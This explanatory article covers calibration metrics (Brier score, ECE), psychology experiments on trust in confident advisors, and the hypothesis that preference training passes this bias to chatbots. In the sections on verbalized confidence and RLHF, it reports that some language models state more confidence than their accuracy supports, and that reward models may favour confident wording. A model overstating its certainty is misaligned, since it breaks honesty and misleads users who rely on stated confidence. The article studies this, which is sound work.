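# Human preference for confident advisors and how preference-trained AI models inherit it

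## What are confidence and calibration, and how are chatbots trained on human preferences?

People often cannot check advice at once, so they judge it partly by how sure the advisor sounds. In this shortcut, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic, people treat a more confident advisor as more knowledgeable or accurate. Chatbots also give advice, and developers train them partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. If people favour answers that sound sure, this training may make chatbots sound more certain than is justified. This section defines the terms needed to follow that argument, many of which come from weather forecasting, and outlines how developers train a chatbot.

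### Calibration and how to score it

Suppose two advisors answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. One says "95% sure" every time, and the other says "70% sure." They are equally accurate, but a client who acts on the stated percentages will fare differently with each, because skipping a second opinion can make sense at 95% and often doesn't at 70%.

Expressed confidence is how sure an advisor says or implies they are, in words, numbers or tone. Accuracy is the share of their answers that are right. Calibration is how closely the two match over many answers. A calibrated advisor is right on about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. An advisor whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, say by 25 percentage points, is overconfident. A single answer is weak evidence about calibration, because even a calibrated advisor is wrong on about one in twenty of the answers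 they give with 95% confidence.

The usual score for stated probabilities comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade forecasters without tempting them to forecast something other than what they believed. In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged over all answers. Lower is better. The two advisors come out like this:

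- "95% sure": (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.2725
- "70% sure": (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21

Brier himself added up the errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his figures are twice as large as today's.

The score is exactly the sum of two parts, which Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call calibration and refinement. To compute them, we group the answers by stated confidence. The calibration part is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each group and the share of answers that were right. The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups. The calibration part is 0.25² = 0.0625 for the first advisor and 0 for the second, while the refinement part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both, so the scores differ only because the first advisor is overconfident.

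The second advisor is still not much help. They say 70% on every question, which is the base rate, or overall share of right answers, so the client never learns which answers to double-check. Foster and Hart illustrate this with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. Similarly, suppose a third advisor is also right on seven questions out of ten, but says "100% sure" on five questions and gets all five right, then says "40% sure" on the other five and gets two right. This advisor's calibration gap is also zero, but their Brier score is 0.12, lower than the second advisor's.

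The quality that the third advisor adds is called sharpness or refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) explains that finer predictions let people fit their decisions to what they personally stand to gain or lose, although staying calibrated gets harder as predictions get more informative. Foster and Hart go further and argue that anyone testing for expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone, because a forecaster can always achieve calibration in the long run by a mechanical procedure that uses no knowledge of the weather.

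The Brier score also gives advisors an incentive to state the probability they actually believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by doing so, and strictly proper if any other statement gives them a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper because an advisor who believes p and states q has an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest only when q = p. This depends on the squaring. If the same advisors are scored by the plain distance between stated probability and outcome, "95% sure" gets 0.32 and "70% sure" gets 0.42, so the overconfident advisor gets the better score. Under that rule, anyone who believes 70% does best by saying 100%. Researchers now use the Brier score in training rewards for language models, where the choice of rule can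 likewise determine whether overconfidence is rewarded.

Papers on language models tend to report expected calibration error (ECE) as well. The researcher cuts the confidence scale into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

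The first advisor's answers all fall into one bin, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25. The second advisor's ECE is 0. An advisor can therefore get a perfect ECE by always stating their overall accuracy as their confidence, which doesn't help anyone tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* that the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Say an advisor gives ten answers with 60% confidence and gets eight right, then gives ten others with 80% confidence and gets six right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.20. With one bin for all twenty answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is 0.

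The choice of bins also changes the ECE of real models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked several models to answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick on one multiple-choice test, the ECE was 0.115 with ten bins of equal width, 0.145 with twenty, and 0.078 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. The answers and confidence ratings were the same in all three cases. A difference of a few hundredths between the ECEs in two papers therefore means little unless both used the same binning method.

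Verbalized confidence is the confidence level a model states in its answer, such as "80% sure". It differs from the probabilities the model computes internally for each next piece of text, which most users never see. Dai and Wang found that GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers to which it gave 95% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence to 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. Each model was overconfident at the value it used most, and neither used more than 21 of the 101 available values, so it is doubtful that the numbers reflect much fine-grained self-assessment. In ordinary use, most answers carry no number and express confidence through their wording: a hedge ("I'm not sure, but"), a certainty marker ("I'm 100% certain"), or a plain statement with neither.

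### Measuring how far advice moves people

Asking people whether an advisor influenced them is unreliable, because they may not know. Psychologists mostly use the judge-advisor experiment instead. A participant, the judge, makes a numerical estimate, then sees an advisor's estimate, and then may revise. The weight of advice is how far the judge moved, as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

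A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who first estimates the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam at 400 km, reads advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km. This person moved 50 km of the 100 km toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. Judges occasionally move past the advice, and researchers commonly count such cases as 1.

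In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advisor's. Averaging two independent estimates equally would give 0.5, so people lean towards their own first opinion. The weight was 0.48 when the description of the advisor suggested good advice and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. Too few of the studies recorded the advisor's confidence to estimate its effect across studies, so the evidence on confidence comes from individual experiments.

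The measure has weaknesses. Researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. Different behavior can also produce the same average. If half the judges ignore the advice and half adopt it, the average is 0.5, the same as when everyone splits the difference.

A further problem for experiments on confidence is that confident people are often somewhat more accurate, so following them can be sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, avoided this problem by using fictional advisors. Participants looked at photographs of strangers' heads and shoulders and guessed each person's weight by spreading probability over ten-pound ranges. They then read that their advisor was, say, 65% confident in one range, and could revise their guesses. In the first study, each participant had one of four advisors, whose stated confidence averaged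 either 95% or 30% and whose first five answers were either all right or all wrong. Because the researchers set confidence and accuracy separately, better advice could not explain why participants might follow the confident advisors more closely.

The same study separates the confidence heuristic from a more flexible habit, the presumption of calibration, in which people assume that an advisor's confidence matches their accuracy until they see evidence against it. Without feedback on accuracy, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so experiments must provide feedback to tell them apart. The design also carries over to software. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the weight people give an AI system's advice as a behavioural measure of their trust in it.

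### Preference training

A chatbot begins as a language model trained mostly on web pages to predict the next piece of text. At that point it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces George W. Bush's name and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text.

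Preference training is one of the stages that turn such a model into an assistant. It means training a model to produce answers that people, or a model of people's choices, prefer. The standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its familiar form for language models at OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT, with the help of 40 contractors:

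1. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. The fine-tuned model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt.
3. A rater, someone paid to compare or score answers, picks the better one. OpenAI's raters ranked several answers at a time, which yields several pairs at once, and they covered about 33,000 prompts.
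4. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and training pushes that number higher for the answers raters chose than for the ones they rejected.
5. Finally the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

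OpenAI's last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so in that step the raters' preferences reached the chatbot only through the reward model's scores. A choice between two answers records which one the rater preferred, but not why. A rater who knows the subject may choose the true answer, while one who doesn't has to go by how the text looks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He calls the reward signal a proxy at best, and says developers must keep the chatbot from over-optimizing it. Sounding sure is partly a matter of style, so preference training is a natural place to look for a bias towards confidence.

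Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Developers also use outcome-based rewards, which depend on whether an answer is right rather than whether anyone liked it. For example, a program can check a sum. Developers also get some of their preference comparisons from other language models instead of people.

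Chatbots may inherit the human preference for confident advisors through preference training. People give more credit to advisors who sound sure, so raters would tend to choose the more confident of two answers, at least when they cannot tell which is correct. A reward model trained on those choices would score confident wording higher whether or not the answer is right. Training the chatbot to maximize that score would then make it sound surer without making it more accurate, and users would believe it because they also trust confident advice more. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose the later part of this process, from reward models to overconfident chatbots. The process as a whole is a hypothesis, and any step could be wrong. For instance, raters might prefer confident answers only because those are more often correct, or the chatbot might already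 be overconfident before any rater sees its answers. InstructGPT, an early case, does not fit the hypothesis well, since Ouyang and colleagues report that it still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions after preference training.

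## When do people trust a confident advisor more than a calibrated one?

The inheritance hypothesis assumes that people trust an advisor who sounds sure more than one who doesn't, even when the two are right equally often. Psychologists have tested this for more than two decades, using stock tips, courtroom testimony and guesses at strangers' weights. Some found that overconfidence makes people trust an advisor more, and others found that it makes them trust the advisor less. Most of the conflict comes from differences in whether people could see how often the advisor had been right, and how much effort it took to see it.

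### Two stock advisors with the same record

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisors' estimates of how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. As Sah and colleagues describe the design, the two always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident advisor's estimates were 15 percentage points more extreme, so if the calibrated advisor gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the overconfident one gave it 80%. Both predicted the direction correctly for 18 of 24 stocks, and the students saw the outcomes.

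In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. When asked which of the two they would rather hire, two thirds chose the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

In the second and third experiments, the students also judged the overconfident advisor to be more knowledgeable. In the third, they tended to believe this advisor had made more correct calls, although both advisors had made the same number. Both beliefs were associated with preferring the overconfident advisor. In a quantitative model of the choices, Price and Stone attributed both beliefs to the confidence heuristic.

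Price and Stone raise another possible explanation, that bold forecasts are easier to tell apart from one another and so may look better when judged one stock at a time. Suppose the moderate advisor says 75% for every stock, the overconfident one says 90%, and 18 of the 24 rise. The overconfident advisor was closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and further away on only six. The overconfident advisor also has the smaller average miss, 0.30 against 0.375, but the moderate advisor has the lower, and so better, Brier score, which squares the misses, at 0.1875 against 0.21. Some students may therefore have been following the record after all, using an informal scoring rule that rewards overconfidence, though this explains their preference better than it explains the mistaken count.

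Evidence is mixed on whether people who think harder are less likely to fall for overconfidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students with a higher need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought) leaned more towards the overconfident advisor. By contrast, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective people rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas that included financial advice and sports. Both findings can be right, because enjoying thought and stopping to reflect are different traits. Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided it varied more from one forecast to the next. This reaction is sensible, because confidence that never varies can't help people decide which forecasts to double-check.

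### What happens when advisors compete for clients

If clients favour confidence, advisors have a reason to inflate it. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this by having advisors sell their advice. A *New Scientist* account of Moore's work, reposted in 2009 by the investment blog Crossing Wall Street as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, gives the details. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Buyers could see how confident each advisor was, but not which weight the advisor had chosen.

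The more confident advisors attracted more buyers from the start, and the advisors' answers became increasingly precise over the rounds. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence had a larger effect. The increase in precision disappeared when each buyer had a single advisor and only had to decide whether to buy.

Radzevick and Moore report that advisors were overconfident both with and without competition, and that overconfidence helped them sell in both cases. Competition made the overconfidence worse, and in a third study it did so even when the advisors differed in quality. But the advisors were real people who chose how confident to be, so the better-informed ones may have claimed more precision, which would have given buyers some reason to prefer them. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about how advisors behave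 than about whether buyers were making a mistake.

In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz and colleagues (2017) had 120 participants compete to advise a client on which of two urns held a coin. Each advisor saw a grid of black and white squares, and the share of black squares gave the probability that the coin was in the black urn. The researchers could therefore compare each advisor's stated confidence with the confidence that the evidence justified. On average, advisors overstated their confidence, and they did so more when the client was ignoring them. Misreading the grid might explain some of the overstatement, but not why it grew when the client was listening to someone else.

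### Confident witnesses who make a mistake

In these studies, confident advisors had an advantage even though people could see some of their errors. But in research on courtroom testimony, *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error damages a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant witness's.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half the versions made a mistake about when a campus thief had left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made the mistake, but less credible when both did. They were as likely to return a guilty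 verdict when the prosecution witness admitted uncertainty and made the mistake as when the witness was confident and made no mistake.

In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first, they believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

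A simple confidence heuristic can't account for this, because the confident witness sounded just as sure as before. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, instead proposed a presumption of calibration, in which people initially favor confident speakers because they assume that confidence matches accuracy. Once people have evidence about a speaker's calibration, they judge the speaker by how well the two match. In two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident, neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. A witness who got something wrong kept more credibility if they had been unsure about it.

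It can be reasonable to react strongly to one confident error. Suppose that 80% of the witnesses who claim to be 95% sure are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% are bluffers who are right only 70% of the time. If one of these witnesses gets a detail right, the chance that they are a bluffer falls from 20% to about 16%. If they get it wrong, the chance rises to 60%. A confident error is therefore much stronger evidence about calibration than a single answer usually is. An error by a witness who claimed to be only 70% sure, for example, would not be surprising.

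These were written scenarios, and participants had nothing at stake. The first experiment had about 12 students per version. The materials also pointed out the error, whereas a client with a real advisor often has to find the errors.

### Free, costly and missing feedback

Sah and colleagues designed their experiments to find out why the results on stock advisors and witnesses differed. Each fictional advisor in their weight-guessing task was either confident (95% on average) or hesitant (30%), and either right or wrong on five photographs in a row. The wrong advisors' guesses were two to four ten-pound ranges away from the correct one.

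In the first study, 184 participants competed for $100 prizes, and guessing well improved their chances. They learned the person's true weight after each of the five photographs. They then saw five more photographs and received advice, but no stated confidence or feedback. At the end, they rated their advisor on qualities such as competence and reliability, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 5.

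The confident advisor scored higher than the hesitant one when both had been right (4.00 versus 3.67) but lower when both had been wrong (2.23 versus 2.84). This matches the witness experiments.

Confidence did not reliably change how far participants moved towards the advice. The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones. Participants had some reason to move halfway towards an advisor who had just been wrong five times, because the researchers had told them that advisors had seen full-body pictures. The formula also used absolute distances, so it would count a participant who deliberately moved away from the advice as persuaded by it.

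The second study, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied access to feedback on whether the advisor was right. One group got it free, another got none, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

With free feedback, credibility came out as follows:

- confident and right: 4.41
- hesitant and right: 4.27
- hesitant and wrong: 2.98
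- confident and wrong: 2.39

The gap between the two accurate advisors was not statistically significant, even though an advisor who claims 30% confidence and is always right is also badly calibrated. People in this study punished confident errors but forgave excessive modesty, so it is too simple to say that people reward calibration. Sah and colleagues conclude that accuracy mattered most when people could see it.

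Without feedback, participants couldn't tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, and confidence took over. The confident advisors' credibility was 3.54 against 3.20 for the hesitant ones, which is a modest difference. The difference in influence was much larger, as these average weights of advice show:

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor |
|---|---|---|
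| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for a ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Only the gap with free feedback was too small to be reliable. Participants without feedback moved 93% of the way toward the advice of a confident advisor whose track record they had not seen.

Participants were more cautious when rating advisors than when deciding whether to follow their advice. They gave a confident advisor with an unknown record a credibility score of 3.54, well below the 4.41 for a confident advisor they knew to be right. If they had fully presumed that confident advisors were calibrated, these scores should have been about equal. But an accurate, confident advisor had about the same influence with feedback (0.84) as without it (0.89). Participants without feedback may have followed the advice because they had little other information.

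The results were more worrying in the group that had to pay for feedback. Only 35% of participants with a confident advisor ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant advisor. Confidence made people less likely to look for the evidence that would expose overconfidence. Feedback cost half the most that a photograph could earn, so declining it was not obviously foolish. But the people who declined still relied on confidence. Among them, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisors and 0.42 for hesitant ones, while among buyers it was 0.67 and 0.68, respectively. Participants chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may also have differed in other ways.

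This doesn't explain the stock experiments, where students saw the outcomes and still preferred overconfident advisors. Sah and colleagues suggest that these students paid less attention because they made no forecasts of their own and apparently had no money at stake. They also note that overconfidence was harder to spot in the stock experiments, which fits the probabilities. An advisor who really was right 95% of the time would make five errors in a row only about three times in ten million. A stock advisor who says 90% every time and gets 18 of 24 right is also suspicious, but only to someone keeping a tally. A calibrated advisor would do that badly only about 3% of the time.

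That comparison also shows the main limitation of the weight-guessing studies, which is that their feedback was unusually easy to interpret. Real advisors are rarely right or wrong every time, so people outside the laboratory usually face a record more like the stock advisors'. Over 90% of the participants in both studies were students, and they saw only written advice. The experiments still show convincingly that feedback can override the confidence heuristic.

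### Judging an advisor without feedback

People who never learn the right answers can still compare advice with their own opinions. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people use an "agreement-in-confidence" heuristic. Under this heuristic, they trust an advisor more after agreement and less after disagreement, and their trust changes more when they were sure of their own answer.

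Agreement can carry information about accuracy. Suppose you are right with probability a and your advisor with probability b on a question with two possible answers, and your errors are independent. You will agree whenever both of you are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If you are right 70% of the time, you will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. This difference is small, but over many questions it is enough to rank the two advisors. You would still underestimate both if you took the agreement rate as their accuracy.

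In the first experiment, 46 participants repeatedly judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Four virtual advisors were right on either 80% or 60% of trials, and said either "I'm sure" or "I think." The two calibrated advisors were always right when they said they were sure, while the other two used the phrases regardless of whether they were right. Half the participants heard after each trial whether their final answer was wrong.

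Participants rated the accurate and the calibrated advisors as more competent and followed their advice more. This pattern did not differ reliably between people with and without feedback. When the group without feedback was analyzed separately, the effects on influence were significant, but those on competence ratings fell just short of significance. This is decent evidence that people can learn something about calibration without being told the answers, though the sample was small.

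Participants might still be misled by an overconfident advisor. The researchers had all four advisors sound sure equally often, so that participants couldn't simply trust whoever was most confident. Even so, "I'm sure" swayed participants more than "I think" from the same advisor, and this effect was several times larger than the effects of accuracy or calibration.

Judging an advisor by agreement also fails when the advisor and client make the same mistakes. In a second experiment, again with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisors' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with the participant. One advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, and repeated most of the participant's errors. Without feedback, agreement raised the advisors' competence ratings, while accuracy had no detectable effect. Accuracy did weakly affect whose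 advice participants followed. Even participants who got feedback gave advisors some extra credit for agreeing. Clients could therefore find it hard to notice when an advisor confidently repeats their misconceptions.

### Correcting for an advisor's overconfidence

A client who notices that an advisor is overconfident also has to discount what the advisor says next. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) gives the example of two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on a maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. If Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation and Emma says 70%, their past errors suggest that Anna's real chance is about 60% and Emma's about 80%, so Emma is the better choice.

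To test whether people reason this way, the researchers had 60 participants watch two fictional players perform a task for 120 trials. On each trial, participants saw each player's answer and confidence, then the correct answer. Every 30 trials, they also saw a summary of both players' records. They then placed 60 bets on trials where the players disagreed, seeing only each player's answer and confidence.

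One pairing matched a calibrated player with an equally accurate player who was overconfident by about 15 percentage points. A participant who corrected for the overconfidence would side with the calibrated player unless the other sounded more than 15 points surer. On average, participants switched to the overconfident player once the two sounded about equally sure, as if they took both players' confidence at face value, though individuals varied widely.

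In another pairing, the calibrated player appeared with an equally accurate but underconfident one. When both sounded equally sure, participants should have favoured the underconfident player, but they leaned slightly towards the calibrated one. Asked whom they would like as a future partner, 77% chose the calibrated player over the underconfident one, and 60% chose the overconfident player over the calibrated one, though the 60% was not reliably different from an even split.

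Inattention is an unlikely explanation. In a control task, two players expressed the same confidence but one was more accurate, and participants shifted towards the more accurate one by almost exactly the optimal amount. They could use a record of accuracy, but apparently not a record of misplaced confidence. However, the confidence scale had words at its ends and no numbers, so participants may have read it differently than the researchers intended. The players also had nothing to gain from exaggerating, and people might be warier of someone who did.

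More information may not solve the problem either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people across two experiments judge the direction of moving dots with seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were 20 points above or below the participant in accuracy or confidence. The researchers compared each final answer with the best one a Bayesian calculation could produce from the same information.

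People adapted to the different advisors, and their accuracy generally improved, but they fell well short of what was possible. They gave too much weight to their own judgment and didn't consistently apply what they knew about an advisor to each piece of advice. Both errors persisted in the second experiment, where the researchers told participants how accurate and confident each advisor was. This suggests that publishing an advisor's calibration record would help less than one might hope, unless someone also makes the correction for the client.

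### Is it a mistake to trust confidence?

Trusting a confident advisor is often reasonable. If confident people are usually right more often, their confidence is evidence. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when police test an eyewitness's memory properly, initial identifications made with high confidence are surprisingly accurate, while those made with low confidence are prone to error. Moore, in the account on Crossing Wall Street, said that following the most confident person often makes sense because precision and expertise tend to go together. Sah and colleagues are more guarded, citing some studies that found a weak link between confidence and accuracy and others that found none.

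Relying on confidence makes the most sense when people can't easily share their reasons. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, expect people to rely on it most in matters of judgment, where arguments are hard to formulate and listeners have to judge how strong a speaker's information is from how they speak. When an answer can be demonstrated, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others without sounding confident.

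Preferring the more confident of two strangers makes sense as long as confident people are right somewhat more often, but believing an advisor's stated number requires the advisor to be calibrated. In the earlier example, witnesses who claim 95% are right 90% of the time overall because one in five is a bluffer. A listener should still prefer them to someone who is right 70% of the time, but should treat "95%" as 90%.

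By this standard, the participants who followed confident advisors without feedback made no clear mistake. Confidence was uninformative in that experiment only because the researchers designed it that way, and the participants could not have known that. There is better evidence of a mistake when people had the advisor's record but misread it, as many of the students with the stock advisors did, or failed to apply it, as in Stanciu and Fiser's betting task.

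Whether it is wise to trust confidence also depends on what advisors are rewarded for. They have little reason to exaggerate if they do well only when the client does. Advisors who are rewarded whenever a client picks them have a reason to bluff, and the share who do is likely to grow. If everyone who is right 70% of the time claimed to be right 95% of the time, the claim would be almost useless to clients, but a client who never learns the outcomes would have no way to notice. People who rate chatbot answers on unfamiliar subjects may be in a similar position.

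## Do people dislike uncertainty in advice, or only advisors who sound unsure?

Most of the experiments so far varied how sure an advisor claimed to be, which can confuse advisors' doubt about their own judgment with uncertainty about the outcome. A doctor who says "I'm not sure, but I think this drug will help" is doubting their own judgment. A doctor who says "this drug helps about 60% of patients" is describing how outcomes vary, and may know everything there is to know about the drug. It makes sense to look for a better-informed doctor after the first answer, but a better-informed doctor might well repeat the second. If people dislike only self-doubt, advisors can be honest about uncertain outcomes without putting people off.

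### "I am not sure" versus "a 57% chance"

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested reactions to uncertain advice and to unsure advisors separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six studies, people recruited online predicted that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice was always good, because the researchers based it on betting markets. Some advisors opened with "I am not sure, but" and others didn't. The researchers also varied the advice itself. For example, an advisor might say that the Chicago Cubs would win or that they had a 57% chance of winning.

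Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020). They marked down advisors who were "not sure," as the confidence heuristic predicts, but they didn't mark down uncertain advice in general. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economics blog post, quotes the results for each wording. Compared with a flat prediction, participants rated:

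- "a 57% chance" and "about a 57% chance" higher
- "I am X% confident that" the same
- a range of likely scores no lower
- "will probably win" lower

Advisors weren't penalized for saying that a team was "more likely" to win either. This makes the penalty for "probably" puzzling, since the two phrases carry about the same information. Advisors also weren't penalized for saying "I am X% confident", even though this places the uncertainty in the advisor's mind. So the results don't depend only on whose uncertainty it is, or only on how exactly the advisor states it. "I am not sure" is weak in both respects, since it expresses self-doubt without saying how much.

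In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisors. When one made flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, about five in six preferred the one who gave chances, whether that advisor came first or second. This preference is understandable because nobody can know that the Cubs will win, which makes a flat prediction visibly overconfident.

Løhre and Teigen (2023), in *When leaders disclose uncertainty*, tested the distinction more directly by changing only a couple of words. In their first experiment, 259 people read about a chief executive who could fund only one of two projects, and about a health minister with a similar choice. The leader always made a decision, but first said either "it is" or "I am" quite certain or quite uncertain which option was better. Participants' average ratings of the leaders' competence, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

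| | "It is" | "I am" |
|---|---|---|
| Quite certain | 4.72 | 4.93 |
| Quite uncertain | 4.69 | 3.82 |

Leaders' ratings fell by more than a point when they said they were uncertain, but barely changed when they said the choice was uncertain. One rating question was whether the leader seemed confident, so part of the gap may reflect the wording of that question. Across all the paper's experiments, the effect was 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.89 in this one.

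Participants nonetheless said that leaders should be open about uncertainty, and they rated those who said "I am uncertain" as more honest about it. People who say they want candour may still think less of a candid advisor. Løhre and Teigen point out that earlier experiments on witnesses and advisors used phrases such as "I'm certain of it" and "Your advisor is X% confident." Those experiments may therefore have measured reactions to self-doubt more than reactions to uncertain advice.

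### Adding a range to a best guess

People may think well of an advisor and still ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured what people did with advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. They paid participants for accuracy and preregistered every study, meaning they filed their plans in advance.

In one study, participants predicted how many points two American football teams would score in total, and then saw a statistical model's prediction. One group read only the model's best prediction, such as 45 points. The other also read a confidence interval, which is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

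The other studies varied this design. In the sixth and twelfth, the advice came from a human advisor, and in the third, participants made a single choice covering all the games. In the tenth and eleventh, they could revise their own number, so the results are weights of advice. The other percentages show how often participants chose the advice over their own prediction:

| Study | What participants predicted | Without interval | With interval | Statistically significant? |
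|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball points | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2 | Basketball points | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3 | Basketball points | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 4 | Baseball hits | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5 | Baseball hits | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6 | Baseball hits | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| 7 | Baseball hits | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| 8 | Football points | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| 9 | Football points | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
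| 10 | Football points | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| 11 | US deaths from COVID-19 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 12 | Other people's survey answers | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) | Yes, for both |

In 11 of the 12 studies, people used the advice more when it included an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, at about 3 percentage points in the sports studies and 6 in the survey study. But if admitting uncertainty drove people away, they should have used the advice less when it included an interval.

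The effect didn't detectably change when participants saw how the advisor's earlier predictions had turned out, or when the advice was worse. In the seventh study, the researchers made some of the predictions worse by adding or subtracting between five and eight hits. Participants followed the worse advice less often, but adding an interval made them more likely to follow it, by about as much as it did for the good advice.

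### Why a range might persuade people

Gaertig and Simmons offer two explanations. The first is that people know games and epidemics are hard to predict, so they find an advisor more credible for acknowledging it. The twelfth study provides some support. Participants guessed how many of 100 earlier respondents had, for example, preferred politics to sports. They rated the advisor's guesses as slightly more accurate when the guesses included an interval (5.67 or 5.77 out of 9) than when they didn't (5.37). Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, the interval's effect on choices shrank by about two thirds. This analysis was exploratory, so it can't establish that the higher ratings caused the choices.

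People in that study followed the advice equally often whether it came with a 75% interval or a wider 95% one. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people mainly value seeing that an advisor has taken uncertainty into account, and care less about how much uncertainty there is. They limit this claim to intervals of a reasonable size.

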